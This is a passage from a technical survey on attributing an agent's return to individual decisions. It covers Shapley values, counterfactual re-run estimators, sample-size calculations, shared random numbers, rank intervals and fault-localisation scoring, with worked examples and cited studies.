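The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members, handles both cases. The analyst starts with every decision replaced, restores the original decisions one at a time, and records how much each one adds to the return. That amount can depend on which decisions were restored earlier, so the analyst averages it over all possible orders. The agent still reaches the levers in the same sequence, whatever order the analyst uses to restore the decisions.

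| Order of giving back | Either lever is enough | Both levers are needed |
|---|---|---|
| First lever, then second | First adds 1, second adds 0 | First adds 0, second adds 1 |
| Second lever, then first | Second adds 1, first adds 0 | Second adds 0, first adds 1 |
| Average | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |

In both versions, the two values are 0.5 and add up to the 1 that the agent earned.

For an episode with $T$ decisions, let $v(S)$ be the expected return when the agent keeps its original decisions in the set $S$ and takes replacement actions at all other steps. The Shapley value of decision $t$ is

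$$\phi_t = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, t} \frac{|S|!\,(T-|S|-1)!}{T!}\left[v(S \cup \{t\}) - v(S)\right]$$

The sum covers every set $S$ of decisions that leaves out $t$. The fraction is the share of all $T!$ orders in which exactly the decisions in $S$ come before $t$.

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the return with all the original decisions minus the return with none of them.
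- **Symmetry:** two decisions that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- **Null player:** a decision that adds nothing to any set gets 0.
- **Additivity:** if the return is the sum of two scores, a decision's value is the sum of its values for each score.

In the lava example with random replacements, the expected return is 0.9 with all the original decisions, 0.8 if the agent picks its path at random, 0.45 if it acts at random at the bridge, and 0.4 if it does both. The choice of door never matters. Crossing the bridge therefore has a Shapley value of $\frac{1}{2}(0.45 + 0.40) = 0.425$, and taking the direct path has a Shapley value of $\frac{1}{2}(0.10 + 0.05) = 0.075$. These add up to 0.5, the full difference between 0.9 and 0.4, while the one-at-a-time effects add up to 0.55. The correction is much larger on the ledge with ten fatal alternatives, where each safe step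 has an effect of 0.5, for a total of 5, but a Shapley value of only about 0.1.

Shapley values can also change the ranking. Suppose the agent at the two-lever gate also picks up a coin for a reward of 0.8. Each lever ranks above the coin when decisions are measured one at a time, because missing either lever lowers the reward by 1. The coin ranks first by Shapley value, with 0.8 compared to 0.5 for each lever. The first ranking is useful for finding where a single mistake would lose the most reward, and the second for dividing the total reward among the decisions.

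### Backups or partners?

The levers each get a Shapley value of 0.5 whether they are backups for each other or both necessary, so an engineer can't tell from the values which case applies. This matters for repairs because correcting one mistake prevents a failure that needs both, but the engineer has to correct both if either is enough to cause the failure.

Testing pairs of decisions distinguishes the two cases. Replacing both lever decisions lowers the reward by 1 in both cases. Subtracting the two single effects from this leaves $1 - 0 - 0 = 1$ when either lever is enough and $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$ when both are needed. An episode of 100 decisions has 4,950 pairs, so testing them all takes many re-runs but is often feasible. Testing pairs would still miss three decisions that all back each other up.

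In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) instead looked for the smallest set of changes that removes a loss. The study used simple programs that handle payment problems while messages between financial systems arrive late or not at all. Sharma planted faulty messages with known consequences, added harmless ones as distractors, and checked which methods found the cause. The method repaired messages rather than replacing decisions, but it raises the same problem of combinations.

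| Planted cause | Episodes | Repairing one message at a time | Shapley values | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fault | 169 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two faults, both needed | 126 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two faults, either enough | 70 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

In 27.8% of episodes, the effects of single repairs didn't add up to the effect of repairing everything. This rate depends on how Sharma generated the faults, so it doesn't show how common such combinations are in real payment systems. The episodes were also small, with at most 12 faults each, and no loss required repairing more than two messages.

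An early version of Sharma's ranking used Shapley values for messages but one-at-a-time effects for the agent's steps. It failed whenever either of two faults was enough to cause the loss, because a step credited with the whole loss ranked above two messages that split the credit. A ranking should therefore use the same measure for every item.

### Sampling orders

An exact calculation needs the return for each of the $2^T$ sets of decisions. That is 8 sets for three decisions, about a million for 20, and about $10^{30}$ for 100. Analysts usually sample instead:

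1. Put the decisions in a random order.
2. Replace all of them and estimate the average return.
3. Give back the original decisions in that order, estimating the average return after each one.
4. Credit each decision with the change it made.
5. Repeat with new orders and average the credits.

One order for a 100-step episode requires 101 estimates, each from several runs. Most of these runs must start near the beginning of the episode because the replaced decisions may include early ones.

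Shah uses this method for language-model agents and pairs each order with its reverse. If one order puts a lever before its backup, the reverse puts the backup first, so each pair of orders splits the credit evenly between the two. The software goes through each order to the end, even if the estimates seem to have settled, because stopping early could miss a decisive late step.

Shah tested the estimator on a synthetic three-step run that fails only if two of the steps both go wrong. If $q$ is the chance that a redrawn step goes wrong, redrawing both steps leaves a failure rate of $q^2$. The recorded run failed, so the two mistakes together account for $1 - q^2$. This was 0.91 in the test, so $q$ was 0.3, and the other columns of the table follow from that value.

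| Step | Effect with the other mistake kept | Effect with the other step redrawn | Exact Shapley value | Shah's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.455 | 0.44 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.455 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 | About 0 |
| Sum | 1.40 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.909 |

Keeping the other mistake in place overstates a step's effect, while redrawing the other step understates it. The estimates are close to the exact values. The match between 0.909 and 0.91 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the credits within each order always add up to the total, even if the split is wrong. The nearly equal values for the first two steps are better evidence that the split is right, though they come from one small model with a known answer.

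The factual re-runs from the section on later decisions would give 0.21 for the first step and 0.70 for the second, which also add up to 0.91. These values measure what each step adds when the steps are considered only in the order they happened. When two mistakes are equally necessary, that order gives most of the credit to the later one. Averaging over orders removes this bias.

### Counterfactual Shapley credit

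Li and colleagues compute Shapley values for one recorded episode. To find out what a set of decisions contributed, they replace the whole set and simulate the episode again from its first state. At each step:

1. If the step belongs to the set, a baseline policy picks the action.
2. If it doesn't, and the agent is in the same state as in the recording, the agent repeats its recorded action.
3. If it doesn't, and the state is different, the original policy chooses again.
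4. The simulator then keeps the recorded result or draws a new one, following the independent-noise rule from the previous section.

The set's contribution is the recorded return minus the simulated return. Keeping a decision means letting the policy choose an action in the simulation, rather than replaying the recorded action, which might not make sense in the simulated situation.

They set four conditions for causal credit:

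- **Causal admissibility:** an action with no effect on the outcome gets zero credit.
- **Causal power:** an action that affects the outcome gets some credit.
- **Causal normality:** of two actions with the same effect, the one that the baseline would more probably have replaced with something worse gets more credit.
- **Causal effect scaling:** with the same baseline, a larger effect earns more credit.

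The theory behind the method comes from *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025), which illustrates normality with a forest fire. The fire needed both lightning and oxygen, but lightning is a better explanation because forests normally have oxygen but not lightning.

Li and colleagues state that their values meet all four conditions, but the causal power condition can fail. Suppose a key opens only the door of its own colour, and opening a door earns 1. The policy always takes a red key and then always tries a red door, whichever key it holds. The baseline takes a blue key and tries a blue door. Replacing either decision alone loses the reward, but replacing both keeps it. Compared with taking the blue key, taking the red key changes the reward by +1 if the agent tries the red door and by −1 if it tries the blue one, so its average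 effect is 0. The choice of door also gets 0. Their proof misses this case because it infers that a sum is nonzero when one of its terms is nonzero.

Lee and colleagues noticed that credits can cancel, so they proved only that this almost never happens across all possible models. That result is less reassuring for games where every outcome is exactly 0 or 1, because these values cancel easily. To address this, they report the variance of a decision's contributions alongside the average. For the red key, the variance is 1, so the decision does matter.

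### A linear-time estimator

Sampling sets separately for each decision would take about $T^2M$ simulated steps, with $M$ sets per decision. Li and colleagues use every simulated episode to update all $T$ values at once, which takes about $TM$ steps. If $G$ is the recorded return and $G_Z$ the return after replacing the set $Z$, the estimate is

$$\hat\phi_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\kappa_t(Z_m)}{Q(Z_m)}\left(G - G_{Z_m}\right)$$

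$$\kappa_t(Z) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{T\binom{T-1}{|Z|-1}} & \text{if } t \in Z \\[2ex] -\dfrac{1}{T\binom{T-1}{|Z|}} & \text{if } t \notin Z \end{cases}$$

$Q(Z)$ is the probability of drawing the set $Z$. A lost reward raises the value of the decisions in the replaced set and lowers the value of those outside it. With the gate that needs both levers, replacing any of the three possible sets loses a reward of 1, and the weights for the first lever are $\frac{1}{2}$, $-\frac{1}{2}$ and $\frac{1}{2}$, so its value is again 0.5. The method draws very small and very large sets most often because they have the largest weights.

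The amount of computation grows linearly only if the number of samples is fixed. In most of their training runs, Li and colleagues sampled one set per episode and relied on many episodes to average out the noise. To explain the 13-step key-and-door run, they sampled 4,096 sets, half as many as the 8,192 possible sets.

### Skill, luck and a combination lock

Li and colleagues' Skill vs. Luck test lasts 100 steps, and the agent chooses a branch with its first action. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the agent earns a reward of 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss near the start determines the reward, and the agent's later actions don't affect it.

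This is a hard case for measures that score one decision at a time. If the policy acts at random, both branches give an average reward of 0.5, so the first action has an advantage of zero. Choosing the skill branch raises the expected reward only if the policy then takes the right last action. After a win on the skill branch, an exact calculation with these two decisions and a random baseline gives 0.125 to the first action and 0.375 to the last. On the luck branch, the last action gets 0, and the first gets 0.25 after a win and −0.25 after a loss. The first action's credit there averages to 0, but the choice of branch still gets more credit after a lucky win than after a skilful one.

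When Li and colleagues trained agents on this test without added noise, several older methods matched or beat theirs. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, their method learned the right policy most reliably. In a related test, only the first of 100 actions affected a noisy final reward. Their method succeeded in every run, compared with about 58% of runs for the older algorithm REINFORCE and 5% for PPO.

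In the Combinatorial Lock, the agent needs a whole sequence of correct actions to earn the full reward, and at every step it can take a shortcut worth about half as much. Every training run began with one recorded success. Only the new method combined with a scheme for replaying important episodes kept working beyond 10 steps, and neither part worked alone. All the other methods had failed by 15 steps. The combination simulated 16 extra episodes for each real one, so it learned from fewer episodes but didn't reduce the total amount of simulation. Its performance fell in the longest locks, where replacing a random set of actions almost always breaks the sequence and most simulated episodes earn nothing.

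These experiments measure how fast a policy learns, not how well the credits rank a finished policy's decisions. In training, the baseline is the policy itself, so every decision of a deterministic policy would get zero credit, just as its advantages are zero. To rank decisions, the analyst has to choose another baseline.

### Grouping decisions

Treating several decisions as one reduces the number of sets to test. Dividing a 200-step episode into ten phases leaves only 1,024 sets of phases. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) similarly divides episodes into blocks for robot policies that act on images and instructions. Each block covers one type of input during one phase, and the method re-runs the task with different blocks altered. However, the analyst has to choose sensible groups in advance, and two decisions that work together may be far apart in the episode.

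Levin and Chockler (2024), in *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, look for groups of decisions in the data. The default action in their method is to repeat the previous action.

1. **Sample sets of states.** In one batch of runs, the agent takes the default in most states. When a run succeeds anyway, they record the few states where the policy still chose. In another batch, the agent takes the default in only a few states, and they record those states when the run fails.
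2. **Turn each set into a vector.** The vector has one entry per state. States that the policy controlled in a successful run get positive numbers, and states whose replacement came before a failure get negative ones. The size depends on the reward, and states that appear in many sets count for less. This weighting adapts a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document.
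3. **Find states that vary together.** Principal component analysis finds the combinations of states that account for most of the variation between the vectors. The states with the largest weights in one combination form a cluster.
4. **Rank the clusters.** The policy acts only in one cluster's states and takes the default everywhere else. The average reward is the cluster's score.

Levin and Chockler compared the clusters with two rankings of single states, one based on statistical fault localisation and one on how often the agent visits each state. They measured how much reward pruned policies recovered, and no method was best in every game. Clustering had its best results in two Atari games, Bowling and Krull. In Bowling, all three versions of clustering needed fewer states than fault localisation to recover most of the reward, but more than the ranking by visits. In Krull, one version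 recovered the most reward for a given share of actions taken by the policy. Levin and Chockler suggest that Krull has states that matter little individually but a lot together, which would explain the result, but they didn't test this by restoring the states in a cluster one at a time.

The scoring step has the opposite weakness to replacing one decision at a time. A cluster gets a high score if its decisions can earn reward while all other decisions follow the default. If a gate has two levers in different clusters, both clusters score 0 when the gate needs both levers, and both get the full score when either lever is enough.

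### Combinations that never happen

Shapley values average over many sets of replacements, including some that would never occur in practice. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) makes this objection to Shapley values for a classifier's input features. It argues that some sets should not count at all, and that counting them can give zero importance to a relevant feature or nonzero importance to an irrelevant one.

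Decisions are hard to evaluate in combination because later ones respond to earlier ones. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, discuss an assassin who poisons a victim's coffee only after seeing a bodyguard add an antidote, so the victim survives. Without the antidote, the assassin would not have used the poison. But if the analyst removes the antidote and keeps the poison, the victim dies, and the bodyguard appears to have saved a life. With recorded actions held fixed in this way, the bodyguard's Shapley value is 0.5 and the assassin's is −0.5.

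The same problem arises outside such stories. Triantafyllou and colleagues studied a card game in which the players take 12 actions in total, and found that a standard definition of causation usually classified at least two actions as causes without properly accounting for what the players were responding to.

Li and colleagues' simulation avoids this error. When the bodyguard adds no antidote, the assassin is in a different state and chooses again, so there is no poison and both values are 0. Only the replacement actions are still artificial, as they are in a one-at-a-time test. If the baseline is the policy itself, the policy could have produced every simulated episode, but that baseline can't rank the decisions of a deterministic policy.

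The reply is weaker when the baseline is random. The Shapley formula gives each set size the same total weight, so for a decision in a 100-step episode, half the weight falls on sets in which the agent also acts at random in at least 50 of the other 99 steps. A policy that works reliably will never have such an episode. Someone who wants to know which lapses would hurt the policy would do better with one-at-a-time effects and tests of pairs of decisions to find those that back each other up, even though these numbers won't add up to the return.

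## How many re-runs does a reliable ranking need?

When the policy and the environment are both deterministic, one run per action gives a decision's exact effect, so the ranking has no sampling error. Otherwise, each effect is estimated by averaging a limited number of runs, and the estimate depends partly on chance. A few dozen re-runs are often enough to detect a large effect, but putting two similar effects in the right order can take thousands.

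### Detecting an effect and ordering two effects

Suppose every re-run ends in success or failure. The analyst makes $n$ factual re-runs, which succeed with probability $p_1$, and $n$ replacement runs, which succeed with probability $p_2$. Statisticians call each of these two sets an arm. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error in the estimated effect, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

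A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of $n$, the number of re-runs, so halving it takes four times as many re-runs.

For example, in both states A and B from the section on replacement actions, the policy's action succeeds with probability 0.9. A uniformly random replacement succeeds with probability 0.60 in A and 0.633 in B, so the effects are 0.30 and 0.267 (rounded to 0.27 in the earlier table). An interval that excludes zero takes about 15 re-runs per arm for A and about 18 for B.

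To put A and B in order, the analyst has to estimate the gap between their effects, which is only 0.033. The sampling errors of all four success rates now add up:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times (0.09 + 0.24 + 0.09 + 0.232)}{0.0333^2} \approx 2{,}250$$

This is about 160 times as many re-runs as detecting the effect in A requires. The gap is nine times smaller than that effect, which multiplies the number by 81, and having four uncertain rates instead of two roughly doubles it. The result is so sensitive to the gap that rounding the effect to 0.27 would raise it from 2,250 to about 2,790.

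Even with 2,250 re-runs per arm, the interval has only about a 50% chance of excluding zero, because the estimated gap is as likely to fall below the true gap as above it. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 4,600 re-runs per arm. With 50 re-runs per arm, the analyst gets the order right about 61% of the time, not much better than guessing.

The analyst can reduce the number of re-runs by trying each action equally often instead of drawing replacements at random. This removes the random variation in how often each action comes up, and it lowers the number of re-runs needed for A and B from about 2,250 to about 1,500. But few users of a ranking would care whether a decision is worth 0.30 or 0.267, so it often makes more sense to report a tie.

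### The cost of a whole episode

An episode with $T$ decisions needs $2nT$ continuations averaging about $T/2$ steps, or about $nT^2$ steps in total. For 100 decisions, 50 re-runs per arm take half a million steps, as calculated earlier, and 2,250 per arm take 22.5 million. Doubling the length of the episode quadruples the total number of steps, since there are twice as many decisions and the continuations are twice as long.

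Computing time adds up quickly when every step calls a language model. Zhang ran 27,520 continuations in the text game ALFWorld with a 7-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. They took about 28 hours on one A100 graphics processor, or 3.7 seconds each. At that speed, ranking all the decisions in a 50-step run would take about 5 hours with 50 re-runs per arm and about 230 hours with 2,250.

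Researchers who use re-runs for training keep the number much lower. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent on 24,000 runs and tested at most four steps in each, with one continuation per step. These continuations still took 133 of the 321 processor-hours. One continuation can be enough for training because the errors partly average out over thousands of runs. For a single decision, one continuation gives a difference of −1, 0 or 1, which is very little evidence of that decision's rank.

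### Many comparisons at once

Suppose none of an episode's 100 decisions has any effect. If the analyst calculates a 95% interval for each, about five will exclude zero by chance. If half of all runs succeed and each arm has 50 re-runs, each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, and the largest of the 100 will typically be about 0.25, a substantial effect where the true one is zero. More generally, sorting by estimated effect tends to put overestimates at the top, so the analyst should measure the top decisions again with fresh re-runs before reporting their effects.

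The Bonferroni correction limits false findings by dividing the accepted error rate by the number of comparisons. For 100 effects, this widens each interval from ±1.96 to ±3.48 standard errors, so the analyst needs about three times as many re-runs for the same precision. Comparing every pair of 100 decisions means 4,950 comparisons, which requires about five times as many re-runs as using no correction. Separating A from B in an episode with 100 decisions would take about 11,400 re-runs per arm.

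### When to stop sampling

The number of re-runs doesn't have to be the same for every decision. Grushin and colleagues, who measured the cost of a series of random actions in two Atari games, kept adding trials until the estimate was precise enough:

$$\frac{t \cdot s}{\sqrt{N}} \le \varepsilon$$

Here $N$ is the number of trials so far, $s$ is the standard deviation of the reward losses they produced, and $t$ is a constant that gives 95% confidence, close to 2 unless $N$ is small. The target $\varepsilon$ was 0.2 units of reward, and the minimum was ten trials. The rule stops after about 100 trials if the losses have a standard deviation of 1, and after ten if they barely vary. It therefore uses most of the computation on the moments where the outcome is least predictable. Both games were deterministic, so one run was enough to measure the reward without random actions.

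The rule can stop too early when harm is rare. Suppose one action in 20 loses ten points and the rest lose none, so a random action loses 0.5 points on average. All ten initial trials miss the bad action with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. The measured standard deviation is then zero, and the rule stops with an estimate of zero. For runs that either succeed or fail, Shah's software avoids this problem by using the Wilson interval for each success rate. After ten successes in ten runs, the interval still includes true success rates as low as 72%.

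The rule also controls the error of each estimate but doesn't ensure that the estimates are in the right order. If two effects are each known to within 0.2, their difference is known only to within about 0.28. A version designed for ranking would keep sampling decisions whose order was still unclear and stop sampling those that were clearly above or below the rest.

### When to cut a run short

Discounting gives another way to save computation. If a replacement changes the expected reward by the same amount at every later step, the share of its discounted effect that falls after the first $h$ steps is $\gamma^h$. Grushin and colleagues accepted a loss of 1%, so with a discount factor of 0.99 they needed the smallest $h$ for which

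$$0.99^h \le 0.01$$

This gives 459 steps. In a 5,000-step episode, continuations would otherwise average about 2,500 steps, so stopping after 459 cuts the computation by about four fifths.

The assumption of equal changes fails when the reward comes late. If a decision determines a single reward 600 steps later, a horizon of 459 steps misses the whole effect instead of 1% of it. That reward is small after discounting, but the decision would still tie with those that had no effect. Without discounting, as in the lava example, the rule sets no limit on the horizon, so every continuation has to run to the end.

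Even with both rules, Grushin and colleagues needed about a week on a desktop computer with one graphics card to make 24,000 estimates. They tested 4,000 moments from two games and two training algorithms, with six lengths of random behaviour at each moment. Atari episodes often have thousands of steps, so the same amount of computation would be enough to rank every decision in only a handful of episodes.

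### How much shared random numbers help

Sharing random numbers between each factual re-run and its replacement partner, as described earlier, can reduce the number of re-runs needed. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the standard formula. If $Y$ and $Y'$ are the returns of the two partners, the variance of the estimated effect from $n$ pairs is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y) + \operatorname{Var}(Y') - 2\operatorname{Cov}(Y,Y')\right]$$

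The covariance is positive when the two runs tend to succeed or fail together. In the lava example, suppose the direct path succeeds when a random number is below 0.9 and the detour succeeds when it is below 0.7. If each run draws its own number, the bracket is $0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30$. If the runs share a number, the covariance is 0.07, so the bracket falls to $0.30 - 2(0.07) = 0.16$ and the analyst needs about half as many pairs.

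Sharing randomness can also backfire. When an agent bets on a coin toss, a bet on heads wins exactly when a bet on tails loses, so using the same toss for both bets doubles the bracketed term from 0.5 to 1.

Two runs with the same seed fall out of step if one of them draws an extra random number. In an epidemic model, even a placebo vaccine can cause this if the program makes an extra draw to check whether the vaccine worked. Buffalo and colleagues propose computing each number from the seed and a label for the event, such as a meeting between two particular people at a particular time. The event then gets the same number in both runs, whatever happened before. The placebo can also be used as a test, because if a change that should do nothing alters the outcome, the random numbers are out of step.

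Sharing random numbers between the two runs being compared can greatly reduce the variance over a single step. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, simulated teams of eight firefighting agents and measured how much burning each agent's work prevented in the next step. Using separate random numbers for the two versions of the fire made the variance 934 times larger. It also made the firefighting appear harmful in 47% of samples, although firefighting can never increase the burning in this simulator.

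Sharing random numbers across actions was not enough to rank them reliably over a whole episode. Moghaddasi replayed each of an agent's 20 possible actions to the end of the episode, using the same random numbers for all 20. After 16 replays per action, the differences between actions were about as large as the noise. For one trained team, even 256 replays per action did not establish the order. The runs have more time to diverge over a whole episode, and one action by one of eight agents may hardly change the final damage. In many situations, all 20 actions gave identical returns in every replay.

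Sharing random numbers can save samples with language models too, although their outputs diverge easily. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) gives different models the same source of randomness when they answer benchmark questions, and reaches the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples. Each answer is a single response, so the saving may be smaller for an agent that takes dozens of steps. The paper also finds that sharing can change a ranking of three or more models when people judge answers in pairs, even with unlimited data. An analyst who uses shared random numbers should therefore rank decisions by their average difference in return, which sharing doesn't affect, rather than by how often the original action beats its replacement.

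### Two measurements of the same steps

The most direct way to check a ranking is to measure it twice. Zhang did this in ALFWorld with 43 recorded runs, after excluding from an original 50 four used to develop the method and three with too few steps that had enough alternative actions. Zhang chose four steps spread across each run, 172 in total, and tested the original action and four fixed alternatives at each. Each action was continued 16 times in each of two banks with separate random seeds, for a total of 27,520 continuations. A step's effect was the success rate with the original action minus the average success rate with the four alternatives.

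The table compares estimates from the first bank, using different numbers of continuations, with estimates from all 16 in the second.

| Continuations per action in the first bank | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Average absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 | 0.092 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 | 0.056 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line, so a few steps with large effects can make it high. The Spearman correlation uses only the ranks, so swapping two tiny effects counts as much as swapping two large ones. More continuations raised the Pearson correlation a lot but the Spearman correlation only slightly. The most likely reason is that most effects were close to zero, and the order among such steps is mostly noise. When Zhang measured the same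 steps earlier with three continuations per action, 105 of the 172 effects came out as exactly zero.

The 95% interval for the Spearman correlation runs from 0.13 to 0.52, so the true agreement could be anywhere from very weak to moderate. The gap between the two correlations is more certain, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.60.

These figures compare steps from different runs. Someone investigating one failure needs the order of steps within that run, and the two banks agreed more closely on that. The median Spearman correlation within a run was 0.600, but Zhang could calculate it for only 29 of the 43 runs. In the other 14, all four steps had the same effect in at least one bank, so there was no order to compare. The four steps in each run make six pairs, which gives 258 pairs across all the runs. In 108 of them, at least one bank had a tie. The banks agreed on the order of 103 of the remaining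 150 pairs, or 69%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Only three of the 172 effects were distinguishable from zero in the second bank, two positive and one negative. Zhang's intervals are conservative because they combine the least favourable ends of five intervals, one for each action. Ordinary intervals would be narrower and probably exclude zero at more steps, but with 172 steps to test, they would also produce several false findings.

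### Does a score find the right step to change?

A ranking can be unreliable and still help an engineer repair failures. Zhang tested this on the 30 failed runs among the 43. For each run, Zhang used a score to pick one of the four steps, the first bank to choose the alternative that had succeeded most often at that step, and the second bank to measure how well that alternative worked. Using separate banks for choosing and measuring prevents a lucky alternative from looking better than it is.

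| Step chosen by | Success with the best alternative | Success in factual re-runs | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence of the model | 10.2% | 1.7% | 8.5 |
| Lowest credit from hindsight | 10.2% | 1.7% | 8.5 |
| Lowest mark from a larger model | 10.4% | 5.4% | 5.0 |
| Chance | 6.9% | 3.8% | 3.1 |

The hindsight credit is based on the probability the model assigns to its action when given the run's outcome. It picked the same step as the confidence score in 23 of the 30 runs, so the first two rows are not independent evidence.

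The gain at the least confident step is evidence that changing the action helped, but not that the score selected a good step, because alternatives chosen in the same way also gained 3.1 points at random steps. The fair test of the score compares the success rates in the second column, where its advantage over chance is 3.33 points (interval −2.1 to 13.3). Subtracting the gains in the last column would exaggerate this advantage, because the factual re-runs happened to do worse at the steps the score selected.

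The study was too small to settle the question. Zhang estimates that if choosing by confidence gave a 5-point advantage, a test with 30 failed runs would detect it only 46% of the time. With 80 runs, the figure would be about 92%, and the extra continuations would take about 33 processor-hours.

Finding a useful correction may take fewer re-runs than ranking the steps. When Zhang chose the alternative at the least confident step from 1, 3, 8 or 16 continuations per action, the gains were 4.4, 4.4, 8.3 and 8.5 points. However, the evidence was weaker in a later test on the same failures, with new continuations and a wider choice of steps. When steps were chosen by hindsight credit, picking the alternative by its success count beat taking the first one on the list by 7.5 points in the earlier test, but by 0.8 points in the later one, with an interval that included zero. Several things changed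 between the two tests, so the drop has no single clear explanation.

### How far the audit generalises

The correlation of 0.330 comes from one small model in one text game, at steps where it rarely succeeded. In the failed runs, only about 4% of factual re-runs ended in success, which helps explain the many ties. A stronger agent would succeed more often, which could make its effects larger and easier to rank, but it could also recover from most replacements, which would shrink the effects and make ranking harder. Moghaddasi's wildfire teams had a similar problem in a very different environment, so it isn't unique to ALFWorld, but two cases are too few to tell how common it is.

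The relation between the number of re-runs and the gap between effects holds for any policy. An analyst can check a particular ranking's reliability as Zhang did, by splitting the re-runs into two halves and comparing the rankings they produce. This needs no extra re-runs, but each half gives a noisier ranking than the full set.

### Rank intervals and tiers

A numbered list gives every decision a definite place, even when the data can't separate it from its neighbours. Statisticians who rank hospitals and countries have the same problem, and they often report a range of possible ranks instead. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) does this for 61 Dutch hospitals. Applied to decisions, with rank 1 for the largest effect, the method has three steps:

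1. Calculate an interval for the difference between every two effects, wide enough that all the intervals are correct together with 95% probability.
2. Count the decisions whose effects are clearly larger than this one. Adding 1 gives its best possible rank.
3. Count the decisions whose effects are clearly smaller. Subtracting this from the total number of decisions gives its worst possible rank.

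The table applies this to the lava example, assuming that the estimates happen to equal the true effects.

| Decision | Effect | Rank with 100 re-runs per arm | Rank with 250 re-runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the bridge | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| On the far bank | 0.10 | 2 to 3 | 2 |
| At the doors | 0 | 2 to 3 | 3 |

After 100 re-runs, the bridge clearly ranks first, so the analyst can use the remaining re-runs for the other two decisions. *csranks* (2024), an R package, calculates similar ranges for one item or for all items. It can also give a set that contains the true top few items with a chosen level of confidence, which suits an engineer who only wants to know which decisions to examine first.

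Tiers are easier to read than ranges, but their boundaries can be arbitrary. The first decision may be clearly distinguishable from the third while the second is distinguishable from neither, so the second could go in either tier. In Zhang's audit, the individual effects support only a rough grouping, with two steps where the original action helped, one where it hurt, and 169 whose effects could be zero.

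## How does the ranking compare with statistical fault localisation?

Re-running an episode separately for each of its decisions takes a lot of computation. Pouget and colleagues instead test many decisions at once. They play whole episodes from the start, replace a random selection of decisions in each, and look for states where a replacement tends to coincide with failure. They score the states with formulas from software debugging.

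### Finding a bug by counting tests

When a program fails some of its tests, the bug is more likely to be in a line that the failing tests executed and the passing tests skipped. Statistical fault localisation uses this idea to rank the program's lines. For each line, a tool counts the tests by whether they executed it ($e$) or not ($n$) and whether they passed ($p$) or failed ($f$). A formula combines the four counts, $a_{ep}$, $a_{ef}$, $a_{np}$ and $a_{nf}$, into a "suspiciousness" score. The programmer then reads the lines from most to least suspicious.

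Two widely used formulas are

$$\text{Ochiai} = \frac{a_{ef}}{\sqrt{(a_{ef}+a_{nf})(a_{ef}+a_{ep})}} \qquad \text{Tarantula} = \frac{\dfrac{a_{ef}}{a_{ef}+a_{nf}}}{\dfrac{a_{ef}}{a_{ef}+a_{nf}}+\dfrac{a_{ep}}{a_{ep}+a_{np}}}$$

The Ochiai score of a line of code is 1 when every failing test ran the line and no passing test did. The Tarantula score compares the share of failing tests that ran the line with the share of passing tests that did, and is 0.5 when the two shares are equal.

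Suppose 10 tests fail and 90 pass. A line that ran in 9 of the failing tests and 18 of the passing ones scores 0.55 on Ochiai and 0.82 on Tarantula. A line that ran in every test scores 0.32 and 0.50, so the programmer would look at it after the first one.

In *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (2019), Sun, Chockler and colleagues say there are more than a hundred such formulas and advise using several together, because none is best for every program. Pouget and colleagues use Ochiai, Tarantula, Wong-II and Zoltar. Wong-II is $a_{ef} - a_{ep}$. Zoltar resembles Ochiai but heavily penalises a line that some failing tests skipped and some passing tests ran.

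### From program lines to states

In the policy version, states take the place of program lines, and following the policy in a state takes the place of executing a line.

1. Choose a condition that divides episodes into passes and failures. In CartPole, an episode passes if the pole stays up for all 200 steps.
2. Start an episode. When the agent enters a state for the first time, mark the state for replacement with a fixed probability. This was 0.4 in CartPole and 0.2 in all the other environments.
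3. Take the default action in the marked states, including on later visits, and follow the policy everywhere else.
4. Record whether the episode passed.
5. After many episodes, count how often each state was kept or replaced in passing and in failing episodes. Leave out the episodes that never reached the state.
6. Turn the four counts into a score and sort the states.

The method only needs a simulator that can start new episodes. It doesn't need to return to the middle of an old episode. Each episode also provides data on every state it passes through. Pouget and colleagues ran 5,000 episodes each for MiniGrid and CartPole. They report 1,000 episodes per Atari game in one place and 500 in another. Computing a ranking took 10 to 36 minutes.

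However, the data are spread unevenly. With 5,000 episodes and a replacement rate of 0.2, a state that every episode reaches is replaced about 1,000 times, but a state that only 1% of episodes reach is replaced about ten times, which is only enough to measure a very large effect.

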